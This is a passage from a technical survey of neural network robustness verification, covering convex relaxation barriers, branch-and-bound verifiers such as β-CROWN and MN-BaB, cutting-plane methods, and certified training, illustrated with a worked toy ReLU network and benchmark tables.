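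With l and u held fixed, the best slopes in α-CROWN give the same bound as the linear program with all the triangle inequalities. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN sometimes gives a tighter bound than that program, because it can also tune the slopes used to compute l and u, which the linear program takes as given. α-CROWN also runs well on graphics processors, unlike linear-programming solvers. LeCates and Wu, writing in early 2026, reported that the two best verifiers in the two most recent yearly competitions, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, were built on it.

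### The single-neuron barrier

No choice of slopes can raise the example's lower bound above −0.5, and neither can solving the linear program exactly. The input x = (1, 0) gives z₁ = z₂ = 1, so both neurons output 1, but the upper line permits y = 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 for each. Setting y₁ = y₂ = 1.5 satisfies all the triangle inequalities and gives f = −0.5.

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains every pair (z, y) the neuron can produce. The pair (1, 1.5) lies three quarters of the way along the line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2). The neuron produces both of those endpoints, so any convex set that contains them also contains (1, 1.5). Therefore every relaxation that treats the neurons one at a time, and describes each by a convex set of pairs (z, y), permits y₁ = y₂ = 1.5 at x = (1, 0) and fails to prove that f is positive.

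*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows the same limit in general form. A large family of verifiers, including CROWN and DeepPoly, compute lower bounds on the same optimisation problem, in which the tightest convex set replaces each activation function separately. Some verifiers instead use the dual problem, which assigns a penalty weight to each violated constraint and searches for the weights that give the best bound. Salman and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, even the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem gives exactly the same bound as the tightest neuron-by-neuron relaxation.

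The theorem does not show whether the limit matters in practice, since existing verifiers might have been far below it. Salman and colleagues solved the relaxed problem exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The certified radii were only slightly larger than those from an older and much faster method. The smallest adversarial changes that PGD found were consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radii. A weak attack could explain part of that gap, but exact mixed-integer results, where available, showed a similar gap, so the relaxation seems to cause most of it.

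The barrier applies only to single-neuron relaxations that relate y to the neuron's own weighted sum z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) still treats one neuron at a time but relates y to all the separate inputs that go into z. In the example, y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) can never exceed 1 + x₂, because x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least −1. Similarly, y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two inequalities gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 and therefore f ≥ 0.5, the exact minimum. At x = (1, 0) the new inequalities allow each neuron at most 1, its true value. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm based on such inequalities outperformed the best possible result for any method subject to the barrier. Other verifiers overcome the barrier with joint constraints on several neurons, as MN-BaB does, or on a selected few, as in *Neural Network Verification using Partial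 Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026).

### Replacing the box for ℓ2 perturbations

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, locate the loss more precisely. A verifier first encloses the possible values of z in a simple set and then draws lines that are valid over that set. α-CROWN uses a box as the set, and its lines are the best possible for that box. In the example, y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 holds with equality at the corner z = (2, 2) of the square. This corner lies outside the diamond of values that the network can produce, but the lines must still be valid there.

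For ℓ2 perturbations, a box around the ball includes more unnecessary space as the number of dimensions n grows, because its corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) requires the linear bound to hold only inside the ball, which improves the bound's constant term by a factor of up to √n. On the disc version of the example, its formula replaces f ≥ 2.5 − √2 − x₁ with f ≥ 2.5 − 1 − x₁. This raises the lower bound on f over the disc from 0.086 to 0.5, the exact minimum.

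The advantage can disappear in later layers. A linear layer turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN encloses it in an axis-aligned ellipsoid, which can be much larger in the directions where the tilted one is thin. This does little harm if training has kept the network's sensitivity low. For other networks, Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape and adjust the slopes of the upper lines as well as the lower ones. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without such training, they report gains in certified accuracy of 17% to 57.5% over the previous best methods.

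The "SDP" in the name stands for semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that takes more computation but can handle products of variables. A ReLU satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. A semidefinite relaxation introduces new variables for products such as y·z and y₁·y₂, so it can represent dependencies between neurons that a triangle cannot. Lan and colleagues cite a proof that these relaxations can be exact for networks with one hidden layer but become loose with more. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) shows that a smaller relaxation of this type, which takes less computation, is exact for one-layer networks in which each neuron shares inputs with at most one other neuron, under further conditions on how the two are coupled.

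### Which functions the relaxations can analyse exactly

Many different networks compute the same function, and a relaxation may be loose for one and exact for another. This raises the possibility that the barrier is a matter of finding the right network. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, investigated which functions have at least one finite ReLU network for which a given relaxation is exact, meaning that for every box of inputs it returns the function's true minimum and maximum. They considered continuous piecewise linear functions, which are the functions that ReLU networks can compute. For functions of one variable, the answers as of 2023 were:

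| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

The convex function |x| shows the difference between the first two rows. A natural network for |x| is max(0, x) + max(0, −x). For x between −1 and 1, IBP bounds each term by 1 and the sum by 2, although |x| is at most 1. The upper lines for the two terms are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which sum to exactly 1. An earlier theorem by Mirman and colleagues, which Baader and colleagues build on, shows that no other network for |x| would make IBP exact. IBP can be exact for increasing functions, because they can be built from ramps that each rise from 0 to a fixed height. All the ramps are highest at the same end of the input range, so adding their maxima gives the exact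 maximum of the sum.

DeepPoly and the triangle have the same entries in the table, but the triangle is exact for many more of the networks that encode a given function. A one-layer network with n − 1 ReLUs can encode a convex function with n linear pieces, and each ReLU can be active to the left or to the right of its breakpoint. The triangle is exact for all 2ⁿ⁻¹ of these networks, while DeepPoly with its lower slopes set to 0 is exact for only one.

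With two variables, even the triangle fails on a very simple function, max(x, y). The obvious network is y + max(0, x − y). For x and y between 0 and 1, the difference x − y ranges from −1 to 1, and the upper line gives

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1, where the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network does better. Somewhere on the line x = y there is a point with a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on that line. Within the neighbourhood, one can collapse the whole network into a single ReLU of x − y plus a linear term, without making the triangle analysis any looser. The only network of this form that computes the maximum is the obvious one, and it is inexact.

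Plain interval arithmetic applied directly to max(x, y) would give the right answer, because the largest possible maximum is the larger of the two upper limits. The failure comes from expressing the maximum through ReLUs, and it rules out only exact bounds. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network computes the function to within that tolerance and has IBP bounds within the same tolerance of the true ones. Baader and colleagues cite this result from 2020. It guarantees that such a network exists, but not that training would find one, and it doesn't specify how large the network would have to be.

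Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that treating neurons jointly removes the limit in some cases but not all, and they have since formalised the proofs in Lean. For the maximum, it is enough to relate one neuron's output to the whole previous layer. This allows the inequality max(0, x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which gives the exact upper bound of 1.

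Treating neurons jointly does not, in general, make a convex relaxation exact. Mao and colleagues describe a network whose first hidden layer produces pairs (u₁, u₂) that include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum over the reachable pairs is 1. A convex relaxation of the first layer has to include the midpoint, where the value is 0. If the relaxation handles one layer at a time, later layers cannot exclude that point, even if all the neurons within each layer are treated jointly and as tightly as possible. Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem, since one can insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged until the first layer and the final computation are too far apart to be relaxed together. Mao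 and colleagues therefore propose the term "universal convex barrier" instead of "single-neuron convex barrier". A complete verifier has to combine its relaxation with another technique, in practice splitting the problem into cases.

The choice of network still matters. Mao and colleagues also proved that every continuous piecewise linear function on a bounded region with flat sides can be represented by a ReLU network that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction appends a few neurons that clip the output to its true range, so it requires already knowing the minimum and maximum that the verifier is supposed to find.

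## Branch and bound, and the multi-neuron verifier of ICLR 2022

Branch and bound combines a convex relaxation with case splitting. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If the bound is negative, it splits the problem into two subproblems, bounds each one, and splits again only those whose bounds are still negative. It stops when every subproblem has a positive bound or it finds an adversarial example. Ferrari and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Bunel and colleagues with successfully applying the method to neural networks, and many of the strongest verifiers now use it.

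### Finishing the toy proof by splitting

A verifier can split the inputs or the neurons. Splitting the inputs cuts the ball in half along one coordinate, which works for networks with a handful of inputs but not for images with thousands. Splitting an unstable neuron creates one subproblem with z ≤ 0, where y = 0, and another with z ≥ 0, where y = z. The neuron is linear in both, so neither subproblem needs the triangle relaxation for it.

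This is enough to finish the proof that the triangle relaxation could not complete. The toy network has inputs between −1 and 1, neurons z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and margin f = 2.5 − y₁ − y₂. The true minimum of f is 0.5, but the best single-neuron bound was −0.5. Splitting the first neuron gives two cases:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then y₁ = 0. The upper line y₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1 gives f ≥ 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2, which is at least 0.5.
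- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then y₁ = x₁ + x₂. The same upper line gives f ≥ 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is still −0.5 at (1, 1).

Only the second case needs another split. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then y₂ = 0 and f = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then f = 2.5 − 2x₁ ≥ 0.5. Three subproblems now cover the whole square, and f is at least 0.5 in each.

The number of subproblems depends heavily on which neurons the verifier splits first. Under a common rule, BaBSR, the verifier quickly estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the split with the largest estimated gain. Under filtered smart branching (FSB), it takes the best few candidates from BaBSR and computes the bounds each would produce before choosing one. FSB usually needs fewer splits but takes longer on each.

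### Split constraints as multipliers: β-CROWN

The toy proof used each split only to replace a ReLU with a linear function. It still minimised over the whole square, including points on the wrong side of the split. That did no harm here, but it often does. Take the output h = f − x₂ in the half where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. With y₁ = 0 and the upper line for y₂, backward substitution gives

h ≥ 1.5 − (x₁ + x₂)/2.

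Over the square this is lowest at (1, 1), where it equals 0.5. But (1, 1) isn't in this half at all.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, dealt with this by means of Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights attached to constraints. In this half x₁ + x₂ is never positive, so adding β(x₁ + x₂) with β ≥ 0 can only lower the right-hand side and the bound remains valid:

h ≥ 1.5 + (β − ½)(x₁ + x₂).

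At β = ½ the variable part vanishes and the bound rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the exact minimum of h in this half.

The general method works the same way. During backward substitution, the program adds βz for each neuron it has made inactive and subtracts βz for each neuron it has made active, then moves to the previous layer. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the program can adjust the multipliers and the lower slopes α together by gradient ascent and stop at any point. Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed limits l and u on the neurons, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program with all the triangles and split constraints. The computation runs on a graphics processor and needs no linear-programming solver.

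The multipliers also make the verifier complete. Once it has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each subproblem, but the subproblem covers only part of the ball. Without multipliers, the verifier may get a negative bound from a point elsewhere in the ball and have no neurons left to split. If a combination of splits contains no input, the multipliers can raise the bound without limit, and the verifier can discard the subproblem.

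β-CROWN relies on speed. On a CIFAR-10 network called Base, with 100 properties and a limit of one hour each, it averaged 118 seconds and 208,018 branches per property and ran out of time on 3%. An earlier verifier that used BaBSR and a linear-programming solver averaged 2,368 seconds and only 1,021 branches, and ran out of time on 36%. That is about 1,760 branches per second against fewer than one every two seconds. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since the older solver ran on ordinary processors.

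### Constraints on several neurons at once

There is also a way to prove the toy property without any split. For any two numbers,

max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂) = max(0, z₁, z₂, z₁ + z₂).

The values z₁, z₂ and z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ are all at most 2. Therefore y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, and f ≥ 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The inequality y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 is a multi-neuron constraint. It excludes the point y₁ = y₂ = 1.5, which made every single-neuron relaxation fail.

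The proof needs the limit on z₁ + z₂ as well as the separate limits on z₁ and z₂. The separate limits alone would allow z₁ = z₂ = 2, and y₁ + y₂ could then be 4. A verifier that uses joint constraints must therefore first compute how the inputs of several neurons vary together, which takes time. There are also many groups to choose from. For example, 1,000 unstable neurons form 499,500 pairs.

Researchers have developed two main families of such constraints. PRIMA, a verifier from ETH Zurich, computes inequalities that jointly relate the inputs and outputs of small groups of neurons in one layer. The OVAL verifier uses constraints from Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, which relate a single neuron's output to many inputs. Ferrari and colleagues note that neither family is tighter in every case, although PRIMA's constraints have given better results in practice.

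### How MN-BaB computes a bound

MN-BaB uses PRIMA's constraints inside branch and bound. It takes longer than β-CROWN on each subproblem so that it can solve fewer of them. It runs a strong adversarial attack before attempting any proof, and it tries plain DeepPoly bounds on each subproblem before the slower ones.

Suppose backward substitution has reached the outputs y of some ReLU layer with the bound f ≥ v·y + d. MN-BaB then takes these steps:

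1. **Joint constraints.** It writes the layer's multi-neuron constraints as Py + Qz ≤ r and adds γ·(Py + Qz − r) to the bound, with one multiplier γ ≥ 0 per constraint. The coefficients of y change from v to v + γP.
2. **Single-neuron lines.** It replaces each unstable y by its lower or upper line, applying CROWN's sign rule to the new coefficients. If the neuron is stable or already split, it substitutes z or 0.
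3. **Split constraints.** It adds βz for each neuron split to inactive and subtracts βz for each neuron split to active.
4. **Linear layer.** It substitutes the weighted sums for z, as CROWN does, and returns to step 1 for the layer before.

At the input, the bound is a linear function of x, and its minimum over the ball has the closed form that CROWN uses. This minimum depends on three sets of parameters: α for the slopes, β for the splits and γ for the joint constraints. Every choice with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, β ≥ 0 and γ ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, and gradient ascent searches for the highest one.

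In the toy network the only joint constraint is y₁ + y₂ − 2 ≤ 0. Step 1 turns the margin into

f ≥ 2.5 − 2γ − (1 − γ)(y₁ + y₂).

For γ between 0 and 1, the coefficients of y₁ and y₂ are negative, so step 2 uses the upper lines, which give y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 2. The minimum over the square is then γ − 0.5. At γ = 0 this is the old bound of −0.5, and gradient ascent raises it to 0.5 at γ = 1. For γ above 1, the coefficients are positive and the best bound is 2.5 − 2γ, which decreases as γ grows.

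MN-BaB computes the limits l and u of each neuron in the same way. A separate set of parameters for every neuron would take too much memory, so the neurons in a layer share one set for their lower limits and another for their upper limits.

### Which neuron MN-BaB splits

BaBSR and FSB estimate the benefit of a split from single-neuron bounds. With joint constraints in play, these estimates can be wrong. Ferrari and colleagues therefore designed a rule called Active Constraint Score (ACS), which reads the benefit off the multipliers. After gradient ascent, a constraint with γ > 0 is one that holds the bound up. The score of neuron j adds up how strongly such constraints depend on its output and its input:

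score of j = |γP|ⱼ + |γQ|ⱼ.

Splitting a high-scoring neuron makes its ReLU exact and tightens every constraint that involves the neuron. Computing the score requires no additional backward pass. In the toy network, γ = 1 and both neurons have coefficient 1 in the constraint, so their scores are equal.

Splits also differ in how long they take to process. When MN-BaB splits a neuron in layer k, the limits for layers up to k stay as they were, and it recomputes only those of later layers. If layer i has dᵢ neurons and one backward substitution from it takes Cᵢ operations, the split takes roughly

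2dₖ₊₁Cₖ₊₁ + … + 2d_L C_L

operations, where L is the last layer and the factor 2 covers lower and upper limits. Cost Adjusted Branching (CAB) divides a neuron's score by this number. It favours late layers, unless an early neuron promises enough improvement to justify the extra work. CAB can be added to any branching rule.

MN-BaB is complete for the same reason as β-CROWN. A network has finitely many unstable neurons, and once the verifier has split them all, each subproblem is linear, so the verifier can reach its exact minimum with the best multipliers β. The argument holds only if the optimiser finds those multipliers and the network's activations are piecewise linear, such as ReLU. For other activations, MN-BaB still gives sound bounds.

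### What MN-BaB certified

Ferrari and colleagues compared MN-BaB with β-CROWN, OVAL and ERAN, an older tool that combines PRIMA's constraints with mixed-integer programming. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with average seconds per image in brackets. The radii are in the ℓ∞ norm. The first five rows cover the first 1,000 test images, and the ResNet rows cover the first 100, with a limit of 600 seconds per image.

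| Network | Radius | ERAN | OVAL | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 73.2 (38) | 69.8 (26) | 71.6 (46) | 70.3 (26) | 73.2 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.30 | 78.6 (6) | – | 77.7 (78) | 77.2 (46) | 78.6 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 0.18 | 0.5 (142) | – | – | 17.6 (91) | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 2/255 | 47.2 (54) | 46.2 (18) | 46.3 (18) | 45.8 (18) | 48.1 |
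| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 2/255 | 48.2 (128) | 50.6 (42) | 50.3 (55) | 51.5 (37) | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet6-A | 1/255 | 45 (115) | – | 52 (263) | 55 (171) | 75 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet6-B | 1/255 | 66 (49) | – | 67 (106) | 67 (38) | 71 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet8-A | 1/255 | 11 (363) | – | 18 (497) | 23 (371) | 70 |

ERAN, the older mixed-integer tool, beat all the newer verifiers on three of the standard networks. It reached the upper bound on MNIST ConvSmall and ConvBig, settling every image, and came within a point of the bound on CIFAR-10 ConvSmall. Ferrari and colleagues concluded that these networks had become too easy to be useful benchmarks, and trained the three ResNets as harder ones.

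The paper's abstract gives an improvement in certified accuracy of up to 28%, which is a relative figure from ResNet8-A. On that network, MN-BaB certified 23 of 100 images and β-CROWN certified 18 (23/18 ≈ 1.28), an absolute gain of five images.

MN-BaB's lead over β-CROWN on CIFAR-10 ConvBig is doubtful. Ferrari and colleagues took β-CROWN's 50.3% from an earlier version of the *Beta-CROWN* paper, and Wang and colleagues now report 51.6% for that network, slightly above MN-BaB's result. They also report 79.3% on MNIST ConvBig, which is higher than the upper bound in the table, so either the two groups tested different problems on that network or one of the figures is wrong.

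Ferrari and colleagues also switched parts of MN-BaB on and off. On ResNet6-A, the number of certified images out of 100 and the average seconds were:

| Branching rule | Without joint constraints | With joint constraints |
|---|---|---|
| No branching | 30 (0.4) | 39 (13) |
| BaBSR | 42 (247) | 47 (213) |
| BaBSR with CAB | 46 (219) | 48 (203) |
| ACS | – | 51 (186) |
| ACS with CAB | – | 55 (171) |

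Without branching, the joint constraints let the verifier prove nine more images robust. They added five with BaBSR, and only two with BaBSR and CAB together, because splitting had already proved many of the same images. Replacing BaBSR with ACS, which needs the constraints' multipliers to compute its scores, then added another seven. So with CAB on, the constraints helped more on this network by improving the choice of splits than by tightening the bounds.

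Counts of certified images understate the effect on the search, since an image that would take 601 seconds counts the same as one that would take a year. MN-BaB needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer subproblems to prove the same lower bound with multi-neuron constraints than without them, and ACS usually cut the number by another factor of 10 to 100. On the first four networks in the larger table, however, MN-BaB certified slightly more images with BaBSR than with ACS.

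### Cutting planes from an integer solver

A multi-neuron constraint is a kind of cutting plane, or cut, which is a linear inequality that every real run of the network satisfies but some impossible points in the relaxation violate. PRIMA's cuts involve neurons in one layer. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended backward substitution to cuts that involve neurons in any layers. The method, GCP-CROWN, also accepts cuts on the binary variables from the mixed-integer encoding, which are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one.

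The researchers had noticed that general mixed-integer solvers sometimes settled problems on which the fast verifiers timed out, and needed hardly any branching because their cuts were so effective. So they turned off branching in a commercial solver and ran it on CPUs only to generate cuts. Branch and bound ran on a GPU at the same time and added new cuts as they became available, so it never had to wait for the solver.

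GCP-CROWN averaged 4 seconds and 2,581 branches on the Base network, where β-CROWN had taken 118 seconds and 208,018 branches. It was the first verifier to solve all 300 problems in oval20, the benchmark that includes this network. In oval21, a harder set of 30 problems, attacks had ruled out 3, leaving 27 that might be provable. GCP-CROWN proved 23 of these, while the best 2021 competition entries proved 11 and MN-BaB proved 10.

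The result for MN-BaB comes from a rival group and may be too low. In the 2022 competition, where teams configured their own tools, MN-BaB proved 19 of 30 problems in a different sample from the same benchmark. It came second to α,β-CROWN with the new cuts, which proved 25.

### Cuts from the search itself

On large networks the integer solver may produce no cuts before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, get cuts from the search tree instead, using a method called BICCOS. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active. If a₁ and a₃ are their binary variables, this gives the cut

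a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1.

The relaxation lets these variables take fractional values, so the cut can tighten a subproblem that has split neither neuron.

But within the same search tree, a new cut usually adds nothing, because the remaining branches already have one of the two neurons active. BICCOS addresses this in two ways. First, it removes the splits that contributed least to the proof and checks whether the proof still holds. If the split on neuron 3 is unnecessary, the cut becomes a₁ = 1, which excludes more. Second, it grows several small trees before the main search, each starting with different splits, and shares the cuts among them.

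In the toy network, sharing cuts between two trees means that neither needs a second level. One tree splits neuron 1 first and proves f ≥ 0.5 when neuron 1 is inactive, which gives the cut a₁ = 1. The other splits neuron 2 first and gives the cut a₂ = 1 in the same way. Together the cuts leave only the case where both neurons are active, and there f = 2.5 − 2x₁ ≥ 0.5.

Zhou, Brix and colleagues tested BICCOS on image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two datasets with more classes than CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, BICCOS proved 125 properties, compared with 119 for β-CROWN and 119 for GCP-CROWN with solver cuts. On TinyImageNet, it proved 140, compared with 135 for β-CROWN and 134 for GCP-CROWN with solver cuts.

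### Clipping away what is already proved

Most branch-and-bound verifiers compute the limits l and u of the hidden neurons once, at the start, and then improve only the final bound, because recomputing all the limits after every split would take too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates the limits with linear constraints that the verifier has already computed for other purposes.

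The first failed bound in the toy proof was f ≥ 0.5 − x₁. It did not prove the property on the whole square, but it did prove it wherever x₁ < 0.5. Only the strip with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 remains. There z₁ and z₂ range from −0.5 to 2 instead of from −2 to 2, and the upper lines become y ≤ 0.8z + 0.4. Backward substitution then gives

f ≥ 2.5 − 1.6x₁ − 0.8 = 1.7 − 1.6x₁ ≥ 0.1.

The property now holds everywhere, without a single split or joint constraint.

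Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains all the unproved points. If the unproved region is a triangle in the corner of a box, the new box still includes points outside the triangle. Complete clipping instead uses the exact region to improve each neuron's limits. For one constraint, it finds the best value of a single multiplier by sorting n candidates, where n is the number of inputs. For several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one test, a round of these adjustments took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear-programming solver that was stopped after ten iterations. When a verifier splits neurons instead of inputs, the split conditions provide the constraints.

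Clipping adds to the gains from cuts. On the same hardware, with 200 properties per benchmark, the numbers proved were:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 119 | 135 |
| BICCOS | 121 | 138 |
| β-CROWN with clipping | 126 | 140 |
| BICCOS with clipping | 131 | 144 |
| Upper bound | 168 | 157 |

BICCOS leads β-CROWN by two and three properties here, compared with six and five in its own paper. Clipping alone gained more than the inferred cuts alone. The 2025 competition winner, α,β-CROWN, used β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, BICCOS and clipping together, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

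### Splitting where the failed proof was loosest

Methods for choosing which neuron to split have continued to improve. Li and colleagues start from the point where the failed linear bound is lowest. If that point is not a real adversarial example, some neuron's relaxation must be too loose there. Their rule scores each neuron by the gap between its upper line and its true output at that point, multiplied by the size of its coefficient in the bound. It ignores neurons for which the bound uses the lower line, since gradient ascent on α can already adjust that line.

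In the toy network, the bound 0.5 − x₁ is lowest all along the edge x₁ = 1, and the rule's tie-breaking convention gives the point (1, −1). There z₁ = 0, where neuron 1's upper line is 1 too high, and z₂ = 2, where neuron 2's upper line is exact, so the rule splits neuron 1. In the half that is still unproved, the bound is lowest at (1, 1), where z₂ = 0, and the rule splits neuron 2. These two splits reproduce the proof above.

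Results on three CIFAR-10 networks with 100 properties each were mixed. The table gives the average number of branches, with average seconds in brackets:

| Network | BaBSR | Li and colleagues | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699 (9.8) | 8 (7.1) | 6 (10.3) |
| Wide | 33,533 (25.2) | 52,884 (30.9) | 19,768 (19.6) |
| Base | 63,474 (40.7) | 48,757 (29.4) | 34,936 (26.1) |

The fall from 1,699 to 8 comes from a few hard properties, since BaBSR's median on that network was a single branch. A few hard properties also explain why the new rule did worse on average on Wide, even though it was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of properties there. FSB, which tries out candidate splits before choosing one, still needed the fewest branches on all three networks.

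The coefficient has to come from the relaxation. When Li and colleagues replaced it with the real network's gradient at the same point, the average number of branches on Deep rose from 8 to more than 300,000. An inactive neuron has a gradient of zero, even if its loose upper line makes the proof fail.

### When a tighter bound repays its cost

The running time of branch and bound is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the time for each. In the tests on ResNet6-A without branching, joint constraints raised the time per image from 0.4 to 13.2 seconds, a factor of 33. Each level of a full search tree doubles the number of subproblems, so the constraints have to remove slightly more than five levels to make up for the slowdown. The measured reduction in subproblems, a factor of 100 to 1,000, corresponds to about seven to ten levels. The constraints therefore speed up proofs that need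 a deep search but slow down those that need few or no splits.

Zhang and colleagues ran MN-BaB on four smaller CIFAR-10 networks, with 200 images each, and found that its multi-neuron constraints were not worth the extra computing time. MN-BaB certified 42.5%, 46.0%, 35.0% and 49.0% of the images, while β-CROWN certified 44.0%, 46.0%, 41.5% and 50.5% in a fraction of the time. On the first network, MN-BaB took 68 seconds per image and β-CROWN about 6. GCP-CROWN did better than both on all four, so tighter bounds were useful on these networks if the verifier could compute them quickly enough.

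Clipping has the same trade-off on networks with few inputs. On lsnc, a benchmark of neural controllers, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but cut the total time by only 27%, from 115 to 84 seconds. On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the time, from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping removed almost as many subproblems and reduced the time to 1,166 seconds. Yet on the largest of three drone and cart-pole control problems, only complete clipping finished within the three-day limit, taking 29 hours and nearly 1.5 billion subproblems.

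One way to reduce the computation is to derive joint constraints for very few neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* selects two or three unstable neurons from one layer at a time, using a score adapted from a branching rule. It bounds a combination such as y₁ + y₂ separately for each case of active and inactive neurons, then keeps the weakest bound, which holds in every case. It does this only before the search begins and uses ordinary DeepPoly bounds afterwards.

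On 344 robustness problems for small MNIST networks, the verifier Marabou solved 202 with DeepPoly alone, 301 with constraints on selected neurons, and 94 with constraints on nearly all neurons. Most of the gain over DeepPoly alone came from one network with eight hidden layers, where constraints on selected neurons raised the number solved from 33 to 98 out of 100. On a network that multiplies neurons together and ends in a softmax, however, Marabou solved all 36 problems with constraints on nearly all neurons and 29 with constraints on selected neurons. Using constraints on nearly all neurons took almost two hours per problem on average, while the selective version took less than a minute on the problems it solved.

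## Training networks that can be certified

Certified training includes a verifier's bounds in the training objective. Without it, a network can resist strong attacks and still be practically impossible to certify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) adversarially trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. It classified 72.41% of the test images correctly under attack, but MN-BaB could not certify any of the first ten images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

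### Why adversarially trained networks resist certification

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear layers multiply the half-width of an IBP box by between 10 and 100. ReLUs shrink the box, but unless training has restrained the weights, they shrink it too little to stop IBP's limits from widening exponentially with depth. Wide limits leave many neurons possibly unstable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP could not determine the state of 65.5% of the ReLUs in an adversarially trained network, compared with 1.18% in a network trained with IBP bounds.

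The 65.5% figure overstates how many neurons switch, because IBP's bounds are loose for that network. Mao and colleagues obtained an underestimate by running 50 random points from each ball through MNIST networks and counting the neurons that switched. At a radius of 0.1, a network trained with a strong adversarial method had about three times as many switching neurons as an IBP-trained one, and an ordinarily trained network had far more than either. Adversarial training therefore makes a network simpler around each image, but not simple enough for a verifier.

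### An upper bound as the training loss

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the correct class is well ahead. If dᵢ is the correct class's lead over class i, the usual cross-entropy loss is

L = ln(1 + Σ e^(−dᵢ)),

with the sum running over all other classes. Robust training should minimise L*, the largest value of L anywhere in the ball, but computing L* is as hard as exact verification. There are two practical substitutes:

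L_adv = L at the worst point an attack finds, so L_adv ≤ L*;

L_IBP = ln(1 + Σ e^(−bᵢ)), where bᵢ is IBP's lower bound on dᵢ, so L_IBP ≥ L*.

Adversarial training minimises L_adv, but a low value does not prove that the network is robust. IBP training minimises L_IBP, and any value below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 certifies robustness because the sum is then less than 1, so every bᵢ must be positive.

The toy network from the earlier sections shows what this does to the weights. Give x₂ an adjustable weight w between 0 and 1:

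z₁ = x₁ + w·x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − w·x₂,  f = 2.5 − max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂).

The earlier version had w = 1. Over the square of inputs from −1 to 1, the true minimum of f is 0.5 for every w, so L* is always about 0.47 and adversarial training does not push w in either direction. But IBP's bound is f ≥ 0.5 − 2w, which makes L_IBP about 1.70 at w = 1 and 0.47 at w = 0, so IBP training pushes w towards 0. The network becomes easy to certify but stops using x₂, even if x₂ carried useful information about the class.

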